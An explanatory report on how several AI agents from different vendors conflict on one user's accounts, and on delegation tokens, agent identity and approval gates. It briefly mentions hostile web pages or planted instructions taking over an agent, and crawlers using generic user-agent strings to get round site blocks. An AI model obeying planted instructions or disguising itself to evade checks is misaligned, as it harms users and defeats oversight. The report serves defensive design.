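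Lyu and colleagues built ten such workloads, five from a collection of live server problems and five from a simulated office with email, a calendar and customer records. The original tasks never interfered with one another, so the researchers wrote a second task for each, designed to conflict with it. They ran every workload ten times under each method, using the model DeepSeek v4 flash, and counted a run as correct only if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. Without coordination, 13 percent of runs passed. Because the conflicts were deliberate, the 87 percent failure rate applies only to agents whose tasks conflict, and it can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur.

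For the case of the trial copy, they compared five methods:

| Method | What happens in a conflict | Time | Trial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | There is no overlap | 50.2 s | Right |
| No coordination | Nothing | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Locking | One agent waits for the other | 53.1 s | Right |
| Abort and retry | The agent with the old reading starts again | 63.7 s | Right |
| CoAgent | The agent with the old reading receives a notice and repairs its work | 32.8 s | Right |

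As a remedy, Lyu and colleagues propose CoAgent, a software layer through which every tool call passes. It ranks the agents at the start, and each tool declares what it reads and changes. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether the change affects its work. In the example, the release agent corrected the version with a single command and finished 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's change. If two changes land in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and reapplies them in the right order.

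Over all ten workloads, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time and processed 1.15 times as much text. In 5 of 100 runs, it delivered the notice but the agent misjudged whether it mattered. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running one agent at a time, because the agents kept waiting for each other. Abort and retry was slower than running one agent at a time and processed 1.83 times as much text.

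In Khan's tests, by contrast, checking before each save whether the data an agent had read had since changed added about 8 percent to the cost of one workload and no clear cost elsewhere, while locking cost up to 2.3 times as much. Much of the difference between the studies is probably due to how much work each conflict wastes. Lyu and colleagues designed their tests so that agents conflicted in almost every run, and a retry discarded the whole task.

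CoAgent's design fits Maya's situation poorly. It has to handle every action by every agent, but agent B's clicks on a web page come with no declaration of what they read or change. Payments and emails to outsiders can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them back until every higher-ranked agent has finished. If A had ranked above B, this would have stopped the train purchase in time. But an agent with a standing instruction to watch Maya's inbox never finishes, so B could wait forever for it.

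Coordination is often missing even when one company runs all the agents. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, write that current orchestrators, the programs that start and direct groups of agents, do not track what each agent reads and writes, and that conflicts appear even in simple coding tasks. They propose recording this for every agent and want outside services to offer interfaces that let agents carry out several steps as one unit. This is a plan for future systems, and Maya's mail service, bank and shops would all have to offer such interfaces.

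### A confidential line in a shared document

Better timing does nothing for the next failure, in which the agents act days apart.

1. On Monday a recruiter emails Maya a job offer in another city and asks her to keep it confidential.
2. Maya has asked agent A to keep her moving plans up to date in a document that all her agents can read. A adds a line: "Possible move in March, job offer in Chicago."
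3. On Thursday the landlord asks about her plans. Maya tells agent B to send him the document, which she last read the week before.
4. B sends it.

There was no reason for Vendor A's gate to stop step 2, since A was writing to Maya's own file and nobody outside received anything. Vendor B's gate could check that Maya had named both the document and the recipient. It could also read the new line, but the line didn't include the fact that the offer was confidential, because A had left the confidentiality request in the recruiter's email out of its summary.

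A gate that searches outgoing documents for copied passages would probably miss this too, because A rewrote the message in its own words. Maya's rule would have to stay attached to the information as it moved from the email to the summary and then to B's attachment. With a single vendor, one system could in principle track this, but here the information passes from A's software to B's through a document that stores only text. Hostile text can take the same path from one agent to another. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) lists planted instructions that take over an agent's actions among the failures researchers have already studied.

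The closest reported case involves two agents from the same vendor. According to Mint, startup chief executive Shane Mac had given one Grok Bot agent, made by SpaceXAI, read-only access to his bank accounts and connected another to his company's Slack workspace. An employee then told him that a message in a team channel listed his account balances, the costs of a house project and his regular bills. Mac said that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and that the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

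This was a clear mistake by an agent, so it isn't an example of correct actions together producing a bad result. It does show the limits of read-only access, which kept the agent from moving Mac's money but didn't restrict where his balance information could go.

### Work repeated and work undone

Maya's kettle breaks. She writes "kettle" on a shopping list that her agents share and also asks agent B to buy one. B orders it but doesn't take it off the list. That evening agent C, which she has told to work through the list, orders another. Both purchases are within her budget and follow her instructions, but she wanted only one kettle.

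Some actions are safe to repeat. Lyu and colleagues distinguish changes that set a value from changes that add to what is already there. If two agents both set a meeting to Thursday, the meeting is still on Thursday, but if both place an order, two parcels arrive. A gate that receives only one agent's requests can't detect that another agent has already placed the order, so Maya's protection against a duplicate depends on B crossing the kettle off the list.

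Agents are surprisingly bad at closing out their work. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer while other agents' work conflicts with theirs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which it ranks among the strong models, both failed more than 58 percent of the closing actions. They often did not release something they had locked or hand a task over. The test is artificial, but a shared list of jobs works only if each agent marks its own as done.

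Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes a case of duplicated work. Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked the assistant service Faff to book a courier. The request led to bookings on three platforms, a delayed refund and so many automated calls that the delivery executive asked him to make them stop. Faff is a single service, and Mint notes that humans may write some of such assistants' replies, so the case is at best a parallel to failures involving several agents.

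Agents can also repeatedly undo each other's work, even when each is doing exactly what the user asked. Maya has told A to keep her Friday afternoons free. Months later she asks B to make sure that she has three study sessions a week with her friend Tom. Friday at three is the only slot left for the third session, so B adds it to her calendar. Overnight A removes it. In the morning B finds only two sessions and adds the third again. Tom gets an invitation and a cancellation every day until somebody notices.

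Telling each agent about the other's changes would only speed this up. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent sets *x* to half of *y* while another sets *y* to half of *x*. If the software notifies both of every change, each correction triggers another, and the run never ends. Ranking one agent above the other stops the loop. It would stop Maya's too, but the ranking would then determine whether she studies or rests on Fridays. CoAgent's guarantee assumes that tasks can be completed in any order, but no order would complete both of hers, so only she can decide which instruction should take priority.

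Splitting information among agents causes problems even when their instructions are compatible. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* tested agents that scheduled meetings for professors and students. A single agent with all the context could have solved each scenario, but separate agents, though honest and competent, failed when several requests competed for few free times and many participants had to agree. Those agents had to bargain because they worked for different people. Maya's agents all work for her and don't have to bargain, but each still has only part of the information.

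### Cases on people's own accounts

Maya's arrangement is already possible. *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists four personal agents that connect to a user's accounts: Anthropic's Claude Duet, OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark. They check those accounts throughout the day and act while the user is away, although they usually ask before sending a message or making a payment. A user who connects two of them to one calendar could end up with the study-session loop.

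A limited search of news reports and research papers found no documented case in which agents from different vendors caused any of these failures on one person's accounts. Such cases may be rare because the products are new, and they may also be hard to recognise. If Maya's budget ends up at $650, each vendor's log shows one permitted purchase, and she would have to combine the logs to work out which agent did what.

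Researchers lack a good count of such failures even for agents that run inside one system. According to Khan, finding them in the records of real deployments is an open research question. Two of the papers cite what appears to be the same audit of about 200 recorded runs. *S-Bus* cites it for the finding that consistency errors caused 23 to 31 percent of failures in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents. Lyu and colleagues cite it for the broader claim that more than a third of all failures came from poor coordination between agents. In the later paper, though, Khan says such surveys largely leave out timing failures, because current tests rarely make agents compete for the same data.

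Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls reach. In their framework, they assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents involved, and they treat agents deployed by consumers mainly as part of the surroundings. Maya is the only person in a position to govern all three of her agents.

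## Telling agents apart and showing whom they act for

To govern her three agents together, Maya first has to know which of them did what. If an appointment disappears and the calendar service lists Maya as the author of every change, she can't tell which agent to correct, or whether she deleted the appointment herself by accident on her phone.

A shared gate, meaning an approval gate that covers agents from more than one vendor, would need to identify which agent is acting, because Maya's rules differ between agents: C may buy things and A may not. It would also need to identify whom the agent is acting for, because agent C's vendor has many other customers and only Maya's purchases should count towards her $600. It would then need to check under what authority the agent acts, since the right agent working for the right person can still exceed what she has allowed. A shared record, which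 brings together what agents from several vendors did on one person's accounts, needs to include the same facts.

### Impersonation and delegation

Agent B impersonates Maya when it works in her browser session, whereas delegation would give it its own identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension of OAuth by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes impersonation as giving the agent all of the person's rights, but only within some defined context.

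An agent's permissions can be broad or narrow under either impersonation or delegation. A token that impersonates Maya might allow an agent only to read the calendar for an hour, while a delegated token might grant all her rights. Narrowing an agent's permissions therefore doesn't show who is using them.

Agent A's ordinary OAuth token can carry the client ID of the software that requested it, which would let the calendar service distinguish A's requests from Maya's own clicks. But South writes that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's. In that case, even if the service identifies agent A when it checks the token, Maya will see only her own name in the calendar's history.

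People also create the problem by giving agents their passwords. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this has quickly become a common way to connect agents to accounts. It causes particular trouble in finance, where a bank may later have to prove who made a payment. If Maya disputes the charge for the coat, the bank's records will show only that someone logged in as Maya and bought it.

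### A token that names the person and the agent

A delegated token for agent A might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "login-service",
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "exp": 1791385200,
  "scope": "calendar.read calendar.write",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
}
```

Each line is a claim, which is a statement by the authorization server. The server normally signs the whole token. The first four lines give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, the time it expires (in seconds since the start of 1970) and its scope. The "sub" claim, short for subject, names Maya, and "act", short for actor, names agent A. If the server left out the "act" line, agent A would be impersonating Maya when it used the token.

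Jones and colleagues describe how software obtains such a token:

1. Vendor A's software sends the authorization server a token that represents Maya (the subject token) and another that represents agent A (the actor token).
2. It can also specify the service where it wants to use the new token and the scope it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens. Maya's token may include a "may_act" claim, which lists who is allowed to act for her, and the server can check agent A against it.
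4. The server issues the new token. Whether it names both parties depends on the server's own policy.

If the software sends only Maya's token, the result can only be impersonation.

The "act" claim identifies the agent that received the token, which may not be the one using it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If a thief copied agent A's token and used it to delete Maya's appointments, the calendar service would record that agent A deleted them. NIST recommends methods such as Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which require the sender to prove that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

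### Passing work to a second agent

Now suppose agent A needs help from agent D, a scheduling agent from a fourth company. D only has to find a free hour, so it should be able to read Maya's calendar but not change it.

1. Agent A sends its own token to the authorization server as the subject token, along with an actor token for agent D.
2. It asks for a token with the scope "calendar.read" only.
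3. The server checks both tokens and decides, under its own policy, whether D may act for Maya.
4. The server issues a narrower token, and A passes it to D.
5. D presents the new token to the calendar service, which lets it read events and refuses any attempt to change them.

The relevant part of the new token looks like this:

```json
{
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-d",
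    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

Maya is still the subject, D is the current actor, and the inner "act" claim shows that the work came from A. Because A never hands over its own token, D can never delete anything. The standard allows D's permissions to be narrowed this way but doesn't require it, so a carelessly configured server could give D everything that A had. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, which makes it harder to end a chain of delegation.

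Under the standard, a service must decide whether to allow a request using only the token's main claims and the current actor. It must treat the earlier actors named in the inner claim as information only. Maya might want a rule that no agent may change her calendar at agent B's request. A shared record could use the chain of actors to show her when this had happened, but a calendar service that follows the standard could not use the chain to refuse the request.

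The token exchange standard also has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain from one exchange to the next, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They propose six versions, which differ in how much of the chain each party discloses. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent the actor or classify its type. If one service's tokens mark agent D as an AI agent and another's don't, Maya's shared gate can't reliably apply a rule about AI agents to both.

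Another approach lets agent A narrow the token by itself. South describes two token formats, Biscuits and Macaroons, whose holder can make a more restricted copy without contacting the server that issued the original. This avoids the delay of an exchange. The drawback for oversight is that the authorization server, a convenient place to record the handover, is not involved.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object to tokens more broadly. A token's contents are fixed once the server has issued it, but an agent may come up with actions nobody listed in advance. They propose keeping a live graph of who has delegated what to whom and checking it at every request, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds". The graph would also limit which resources an agent can reach, for example allowing access to proposals but not budgets. They support the design with formal proofs and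 with speed tests on large synthetic models. For this to work for Maya, however, every service would have to consult the graph, and one company would have to keep it up to date for agents from all three of her vendors.

### Vendor, product, instance or task

The name "agent-b" in a token could refer to several things. Suppose Maya has agent B comparing trains to Boston in one browser window and looking for a chair in another.

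| What the identifier names | Example | What Maya can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The company behind agent B | Complain, or block all its products |
| Product | Agent B, version 3 | Set rules for agent B as a whole |
| Running instance | The copy in the left-hand window | Stop that copy and leave the other running |
| Task | "Find a chair under $200" | Compare the purchase with what she asked for |

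If a hostile web page takes over the copy of agent B that is shopping for a chair, Maya needs an identifier for that instance to stop it alone. An identifier for the product would only let her stop every copy of agent B, including the one searching for trains. To judge whether a $400 chair was a mistake, she also needs to know which task it was bought for, because the same copy may have worked on ten other tasks that day.

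Today an agent's identity is often just a client ID, which South calls uninformative. Some companies add the model, provider and version, which describes the product better but doesn't distinguish two running copies of it. Within a single organisation, a system such as SPIFFE can automatically give each running program a short-lived identity that other programs can check. But the organisation has to control the machines involved, and no single organisation controls all the machines used by Maya's three vendors, her bank and her shops. Microsoft and Okta sell identity systems built for agents, but South found that such systems worked together only to a limited extent.

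It is also unsettled whether an agent should keep the same identity over time. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST has asked companies whether an agent's identity should be fixed or tied to a task. With a lasting identity, Maya could recognise the same agent from month to month. A short-lived identity does less damage if stolen, but unless it links to a lasting one, her record would fill up with unfamiliar names. A token could carry both the short-lived identity and the lasting one.

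### What a client ID proves

When Maya connected agent A to her calendar, its software may have given a client ID created only moments earlier. The Model Context Protocol relied on dynamic client registration, which lets any software register with a server and receive credentials.

Open registration saves work when thousands of agents may want to connect to thousands of services, but South points out that a public endpoint with no checks produces large numbers of anonymous clients, with no link to a real developer or company. A program that registers as "Agent A" might simply have taken the name. The client ID shows only that the software using it is the software that registered, or has obtained its credentials. Someone can also evade a block by registering again.

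*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes using a web address as the client ID. The authorization server fetches a document describing the software from that address when it needs it, so nobody has to register in advance. An impostor can still copy agent A's name into its own document, but it has to publish that document at an address it controls, so the server can compare that address with vendor A's.

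This gives Maya's calendar service a reason to believe that agent A belongs to vendor A, which is an improvement on a random ID. It doesn't show that vendor A is trustworthy, that the software behaves as the document describes, or which copy of the agent Maya is running. South considers such metadata insufficient as an identity for an agent.

### One agent's activity across several services

Even a good token usually identifies an agent to only one service. The bank might know agent C as "client 4471" and the shop might know it as "basket-helper". If a $200 charge appears at the bank and a coat order at the shop, anyone compiling a shared record has to work out that both came from the same agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a limit of OAuth, whose tokens each belong to one service and can't link an agent's activity across several.

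Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs. At a minimum, an ID would uniquely identify a running instance of an agent, which they define by its user, interaction history, available tools and memory. The ID could also point to a description of the system, certificates about its behaviour, or the person or company responsible for it. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number. If an agent caused harm on several platforms, investigators could use the ID to connect the incidents and act against that one instance.

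Linking an agent to a person wouldn't require publishing her name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when necessary, much as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation. A shop could then know that a real person is responsible for agent C without learning that she is Maya.

Newer work on tokens has narrowed the gap. The nested "act" claim can link a sub-agent to the agent that created it where the authorization server records the chain, although Chan and colleagues write that OAuth tokens can't do this. If agent C's vendor used the same web address as its client ID everywhere, the bank and the shop would have a common name for the product, but they still wouldn't know that the charge and the order came from the same running copy.

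Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agent IDs have drawbacks. If activity logs leak, attackers could use the IDs to pick out valuable targets and learn which websites a particular agent visits often, then plant hostile instructions there. Attackers could also steal the IDs. The scheme works only if many services recognise it, and a service that receives requests from both agents and ordinary programs would struggle to demand IDs only from agents.

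Privacy may be the hardest problem for Maya. An ID that lets her follow agent C from the bank to the shop would also let the bank and the shop follow it. If C refills a prescription under the same ID, the pharmacy could follow it too. South suggests cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show it has permission without revealing its identity, but notes that fitting them into existing standards and regulation remains difficult. A simpler arrangement would give agent C a different name at each service and keep the list of names in Maya's shared record. She could then link the agent's actions without letting the companies link them by name, although whoever kept the list would know a great deal about her.

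### Browser agents and signed requests

None of this helps with agent B, which works through Maya's own session and has no token to put an "act" claim in.

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by two weak clues, the user-agent string and the IP address. The user-agent string is a line of text that identifies the visiting software, but any program can send any text. The IP address shows where on the internet a request came from, but many people can share one address, and an agent running on Maya's laptop uses the same address as Maya.

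Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, replaces these clues with a signature. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to a website.
3. The website checks the signature against the published key.
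4. If the signature is valid, the site knows which platform sent the request, whatever its IP address, and decides how to treat it.

A valid signature shows that the request came from software with access to the platform's secret key, but not that Maya approved the purchase or even asked for it. The signature identifies the platform and the cookie identifies her account, so a shop could label the order "Maya's account, through platform B". But if a thief stole her cookie and used it in his own copy of agent B, the shop would receive a valid signature and a valid cookie, just as it would if Maya had sent the agent herself. To tell the two cases apart, the shop would need evidence that Maya had let this particular copy use her account, which a delegated token would provide.

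Where an agent runs also affects how its vendor can protect the secret key. A vendor whose agent uses a browser on the vendor's own servers can keep the key there. Agent B runs in Maya's browser, so its vendor would have to put a key on her computer, where other software might copy it, or have its own servers sign each request. Signing individual requests would also produce far more entries than Maya could read. Chan and colleagues doubt that linking every mouse click to an agent is feasible and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. Maya would find a single entry, "bought a chair", more useful than a separate entry for each of the forty clicks it took.

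### What agents disclose today

Staufer and colleagues collected 45 fields of information on each of the 30 agents in their index, which they published in February 2026. For 227 of the 1,350 entries, they found no public information at all. Several fields concern how an agent identifies itself:

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
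| No clear statement on how it handles websites' rules and checks for automated visitors | 16 |
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and IP addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| Uses a user-agent string like Chrome's and a home or local IP address | 6 |
| Supports watermarks in the media it generates | 3 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |

The one agent that signed its requests was ChatGPT Agent, which runs its browser on a computer that OpenAI hosts.

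Staufer and colleagues summarise the figure of 21 by writing that most agents do not disclose that they are AI, but they worked from public documents and didn't test how the agents behaved, so they could have missed disclosure that a company hadn't documented. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of the 30 provided substantive comments. The figures also predate the personal agents that companies launched in 2026.

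An agent may not always use the name its vendor publishes. Perplexity publishes user-agent strings for its software, but Cloudflare, a web security company, documented Perplexity crawlers using generic strings to get around blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

Vendors have a reason to be vague about their agents' identity. Many websites block automated visitors to stop scraping and abuse, so an agent that identifies itself may lose access while one that looks like Chrome gets through. Maya would probably prefer the agent that finishes her shopping. South expects that signatures could lead to a two-tier web, in which sites admit identified agents and restrict anonymous ones. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar incentive, in which a separate channel gives agents simpler pages and higher request limits. Both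 outcomes depend on websites deciding that they want agents as visitors.

### Where the standards stand

Most of the work Maya's arrangement would need is still in draft. An Internet-Draft is an IETF working document that expires within six months unless its authors renew it.

| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange, by Jones and colleagues | IETF Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| Web addresses as client IDs, by Parecki and Smith | Draft of the IETF's OAuth working group; a revision dated November 2026 expires on 6 May 2027 |
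| Actor profile, by McGuinness | Individual draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Draft from June 2026, with an expiry date of 17 December 2026 |
| Web Bot Auth | IETF proposal as of October 2025, with support from Cloudflare, Vercel and Browserbase |
| Agent IDs, by Chan and colleagues | Research proposal |

The finished standard leaves the most important choices to providers. A calendar provider can adopt token exchange in full and still issue tokens that name only Maya, not the agent acting for her.

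NIST is trying to speed up the adoption of identity and authorization controls for AI agents with a demonstration project. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked companies how they use agents and what worries them, to help shape the project. One aim is to trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who gave the agent permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST plans to adapt existing standards for this rather than write new ones.

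The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on 10 November 2026 about NIST's next steps. In its August post, NIST promises further posts, an online resource hub and publications, but gives no dates.

The project may do more for Maya's employer than for Maya. In its February paper, NIST asks specifically about uses inside companies, where an administrator can register every agent and decide which credentials it receives. According to the August post, consumer agents are harder because a business has little or no control over the identity of an agent that a customer brings. The post cites the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on login standards, which is looking at ways to issue agents their own credentials, bound to the user's identity. That would suit Maya well, but NIST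 describes the work as still in its early phases and expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents until it is easy to connect one securely.

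## Where a gate covering every vendor's agents could be placed

A token that names both Maya and her agent establishes who is making a request, but something still has to check the request against her rules before it takes effect. A vendor's gate does this inside the vendor's own software. A shared gate would have to be somewhere that requests from all three of her agents pass through, but those requests reach her accounts by different routes. Zhou and Zhang write that, in agent systems generally, where a system enforces its rules determines which operations are visible and which effects it can block.

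Maya's gate could be placed at the account provider, at the identity provider that handles her login, in a gateway between the agents and the accounts, or in the operating system or browser on her device.

### Enforcing a decision and making it

A gate does two jobs, which separate pieces of software can handle. A decision point decides whether to allow a request. An enforcement point holds the request until it receives that decision, then lets the request through or stops it. A card terminal in a shop is an enforcement point that completes or refuses a sale based on the decision of the customer's bank. Any number of terminals can rely on the same bank, which keeps a single balance wherever the customer shops.

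Maya's shared gate could work the same way, with enforcement points on several routes and one decision point that holds her rules. The enforcement points and the decision point would need a common format for questions and answers. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), written for the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, defines one. The foundation's members approved it as a final specification in January by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026).

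A request names a subject, an action and a resource, and may add context such as the time. If agent C wanted to buy the $200 coat, the enforcement point might send this:

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent",
    "id": "agent-c",
    "properties": { "acting_for": "maya" }
  },
  "action": {
    "name": "buy",
    "properties": { "amount": 200, "currency": "USD" }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "payment-card", "id": "card-1" }
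}
```

The decision point might reply:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": { "reason": "Only $150 is left this month" }
}
```

The standard allows one subject, either a user or a machine. The "acting_for" label in the example is invented, and another company might call the same thing "owner". The companies would therefore have to agree on a name before one decision point could serve them all.

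The decision point's answer can only be true or false. If a request needs Maya's approval first, the decision point has to answer false and attach a note, much as one of the standard's examples does to require a stronger login. The enforcement point then has to interpret the note, ask Maya for approval and resend the request.

The standard also leaves it to whoever builds the decision point to keep track of earlier requests. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorization systems keep no record between requests and expect the enforcement point to supply every relevant fact. Sending several requests in one message doesn't help, because the standard treats them as independent and lets the decision point evaluate them in parallel. With $350 left, a message requesting both the chair and the coat could get both approved, so a company could follow the standard in full and still fail to enforce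 Maya's joint limit.

### At the account provider

Every request to Maya's calendar reaches the calendar service's servers, whether it comes from agent A's connector, a click by agent B or a login with a stolen password, so a gate at the account provider would cover every route into that account. Her bank likewise approves each charge on her card before the shop completes the sale, so it could cap all spending on the card at $600 a month without knowing which agent was buying. The bank also wouldn't depend on a delayed list of transactions, which the vendors' gates did when B and C bought the chair and the coat.

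Rules about particular agents are harder to enforce. Suppose Maya wants to stop agent B from deleting calendar events. B's requests arrive with her cookie, so the calendar service can't refuse B without refusing Maya as well. It could ask for confirmation of every deletion, but then Maya would have to confirm her own deletions too.

The provider also receives nothing from other companies' services, so the bank would still not see a chair bought with a gift balance. A company that hosts Maya's mail, calendar and documents together would cover more of her agents' work than any one of three separate companies would. For example, it could compare the document B is about to send to the landlord with the recruiter's email that the new line came from.

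A restriction can also be lost before it reaches the provider. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The system that issues the credential reduces this to a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would still deliver the summary to anyone, because the credential doesn't mention Alice.

Only the provider can install this kind of gate. Maya can use whatever limits her bank and mail service offer, and she has to set them separately at each company.

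### At the identity provider

An identity provider checks who people are for other services, so that they can use one login for many of them. Employers usually buy identity services from companies such as Okta or Microsoft. In the ordinary consent flow, the identity provider may record that Maya logged in to the calendar service, but it has no record of the token the calendar service then issued to agent A. Aaron Parecki, Okta's director of identity standards, told SC Media that this leaves administrators with a "massive blind spot" about which agents connect to which applications.

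Cross App Access closes this gap by sending the connection through the identity provider. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF draft that expires on 22 November 2026, specifies how to do this. Suppose Maya's employer lets its staff use agent A with the company's chat service.

1. Maya logs in to agent A through her employer's identity provider. The agent's software receives an identity assertion, which is a signed statement of who she is.
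2. The software sends the assertion back to the identity provider and asks for access to the chat service, with the scope "chat.read".
3. The identity provider applies the rules that the employer's administrator has set. It may refuse, or allow less than the software asked for. If it agrees, it signs a short-lived grant that names Maya, agent A's client ID, the chat service and the scope. In the draft's sample messages, this grant lasts 300 seconds.
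4. The software presents the grant to the chat service's own authorization server. That server checks that the grant names it as the recipient and that the software presenting the grant is the software named in it. It then applies its own rules and issues an access token. One sample token lasts 86,400 seconds, which is a day.
5. Agent A uses the token to call the chat service. The identity provider takes no further part.

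(The "grant" in steps 3 and 4 is a grant in Hardt's narrower sense. The standing permission behind it comes from the administrator, since Maya never reaches a consent screen.)

The identity provider therefore controls connections but not the actions that follow. It receives no request until agent A's token expires, however much A reads before then. Shorter-lived tokens would only make the check more frequent. With a five-minute token, the identity provider would check up to 288 times a day whether A may read the chat service, but not what A had read there.

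The identity provider also does not fully control how often it checks, because the application sets the token's lifetime, according to SC Media. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* says administrators can shorten token lifetimes without slowing people down, but if SC Media is right, they can do so only where the application offers that choice.

This is still useful across vendors. If all of Maya's work agents connected this way, her employer would have one list of them, whichever companies supplied them, and could enforce joint rules about permissions, such as that no agent may both read the payroll system and send mail outside the company. It could not enforce a rule about amounts or the order of events. The draft allows a grant to carry structured details as well as scopes, so the identity provider could in principle write a $175 cap into each shopping agent's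 grant. But the shop would have to enforce the cap, and giving each agent a fixed share is stricter than the limit Maya set.

An agent can avoid this gate by using a browser session or a password, or by connecting directly to a service that still offers the ordinary consent flow. Anthropic lets administrators block such direct connections for Claude by requiring a connector to go through the identity provider.

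The Model Context Protocol project has adopted Cross App Access as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which it declared stable in June 2026. At launch, the extension worked with one identity provider, Okta. Claude and Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, supported it on the agent side, and seven services accepted it, including Asana, Figma and Linear. Atlassian, also one of the seven, described its support as a private beta. WorkOS, which sells login software, later reported that Claude's version had become generally available and added Datadog, Notion and Slack.

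Figures for its use come from companies with an interest in the result. Okta counts 25 early adopters, according to SC Media, and an engineer at one of Anthropic's customers says his company connected 2,000 employees. Neither figure shows how many agents one person has connected, or from how many vendors. Support may spread beyond Okta, since the Japanese trade publication @IT reports that Ping Identity and Microsoft's Entra ID also back the underlying draft.

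The method can work without an employer. In *ID-JAG beyond the enterprise IdP*, McGuinness argues that it requires a service that already trusts the identity provider for login and has decided which software and scopes to accept from it. For example, a site that hosts source code could vouch for a developer to a package registry. By the same logic, a company whose account Maya uses to log in to many consumer sites could issue such grants for her agents. But each site would have to accept them, and Anthropic launched its version of the method for Team and Enterprise plans.

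McGuinness also points out a drawback of removing the consent screen, which showed Maya which service an agent was about to enter. Without it, she can find out only if the identity provider or her employer shows her, so her employer's oversight may improve while her own gets worse.

### In a gateway that holds the credentials

A gateway is a service between the agents and the accounts. If it also holds the credentials, people call it a broker or custodian. For example, Maya could connect her mailbox to a gateway and give agent A access only to the gateway.

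1. Agent A sends the gateway a tool call, such as "send this reply to the landlord".
2. The gateway identifies the agent and checks the call against Maya's rules.
3. If the rules allow it, the gateway adds the token for her mailbox and forwards the call to the mail service.
4. The mail service returns its result to the gateway, which passes it to agent A.

Agent A never holds the token, so it can't use the token to bypass the gate. The gateway receives each call in full, so it can apply rules about recipients, amounts and wording, which the identity provider can't. If agent C's payments also pass through the gateway, it can count them against Maya's budget. Of the four places, only a gateway can examine individual actions on many accounts by agents that run in their vendors' clouds.

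Researchers have built versions of such a gate. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which forwards an agent's requests during a session without exposing reusable credentials to it. In SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of one operation, and a custodian holding the credentials carries out only an operation that matches. SUDP's check is stricter because the details must match what the user approved, so approval to pay the landlord $900 wouldn't let the agent pay $950.

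Gateways could also bring Cross App Access to more agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent software, warns that building the exchange into every company agent and tool quickly becomes expensive and fragile. A gateway can do the exchange once for all the agents behind it.

The gateway's weakness is that it covers only what Maya's agents send through it. Agent B works on shop pages in her browser and never calls the gateway. Agent C can bypass it as long as its vendor stores her card number. Agent A may also be able to bypass it, because the calendar access Maya granted directly in March stays valid until she withdraws it. For the gateway to cover A completely, she would have to remove that grant and reconnect the calendar through the gateway.

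A gateway also can't complete some tasks just by forwarding a call. It can offer agent C a tool that orders from a particular shop only if the shop has a programming interface or somebody has written software to operate its website. Otherwise C has to fill in the shop's payment page itself, so the gateway has to give it card details, which C could reuse unless they work only once.

An individual could install a gateway if her agents let her add her own connectors. Maya would need either the skill to run the gateway or a company to run it for her, and that company would hold the credentials to all her accounts.

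### In the operating system or browser

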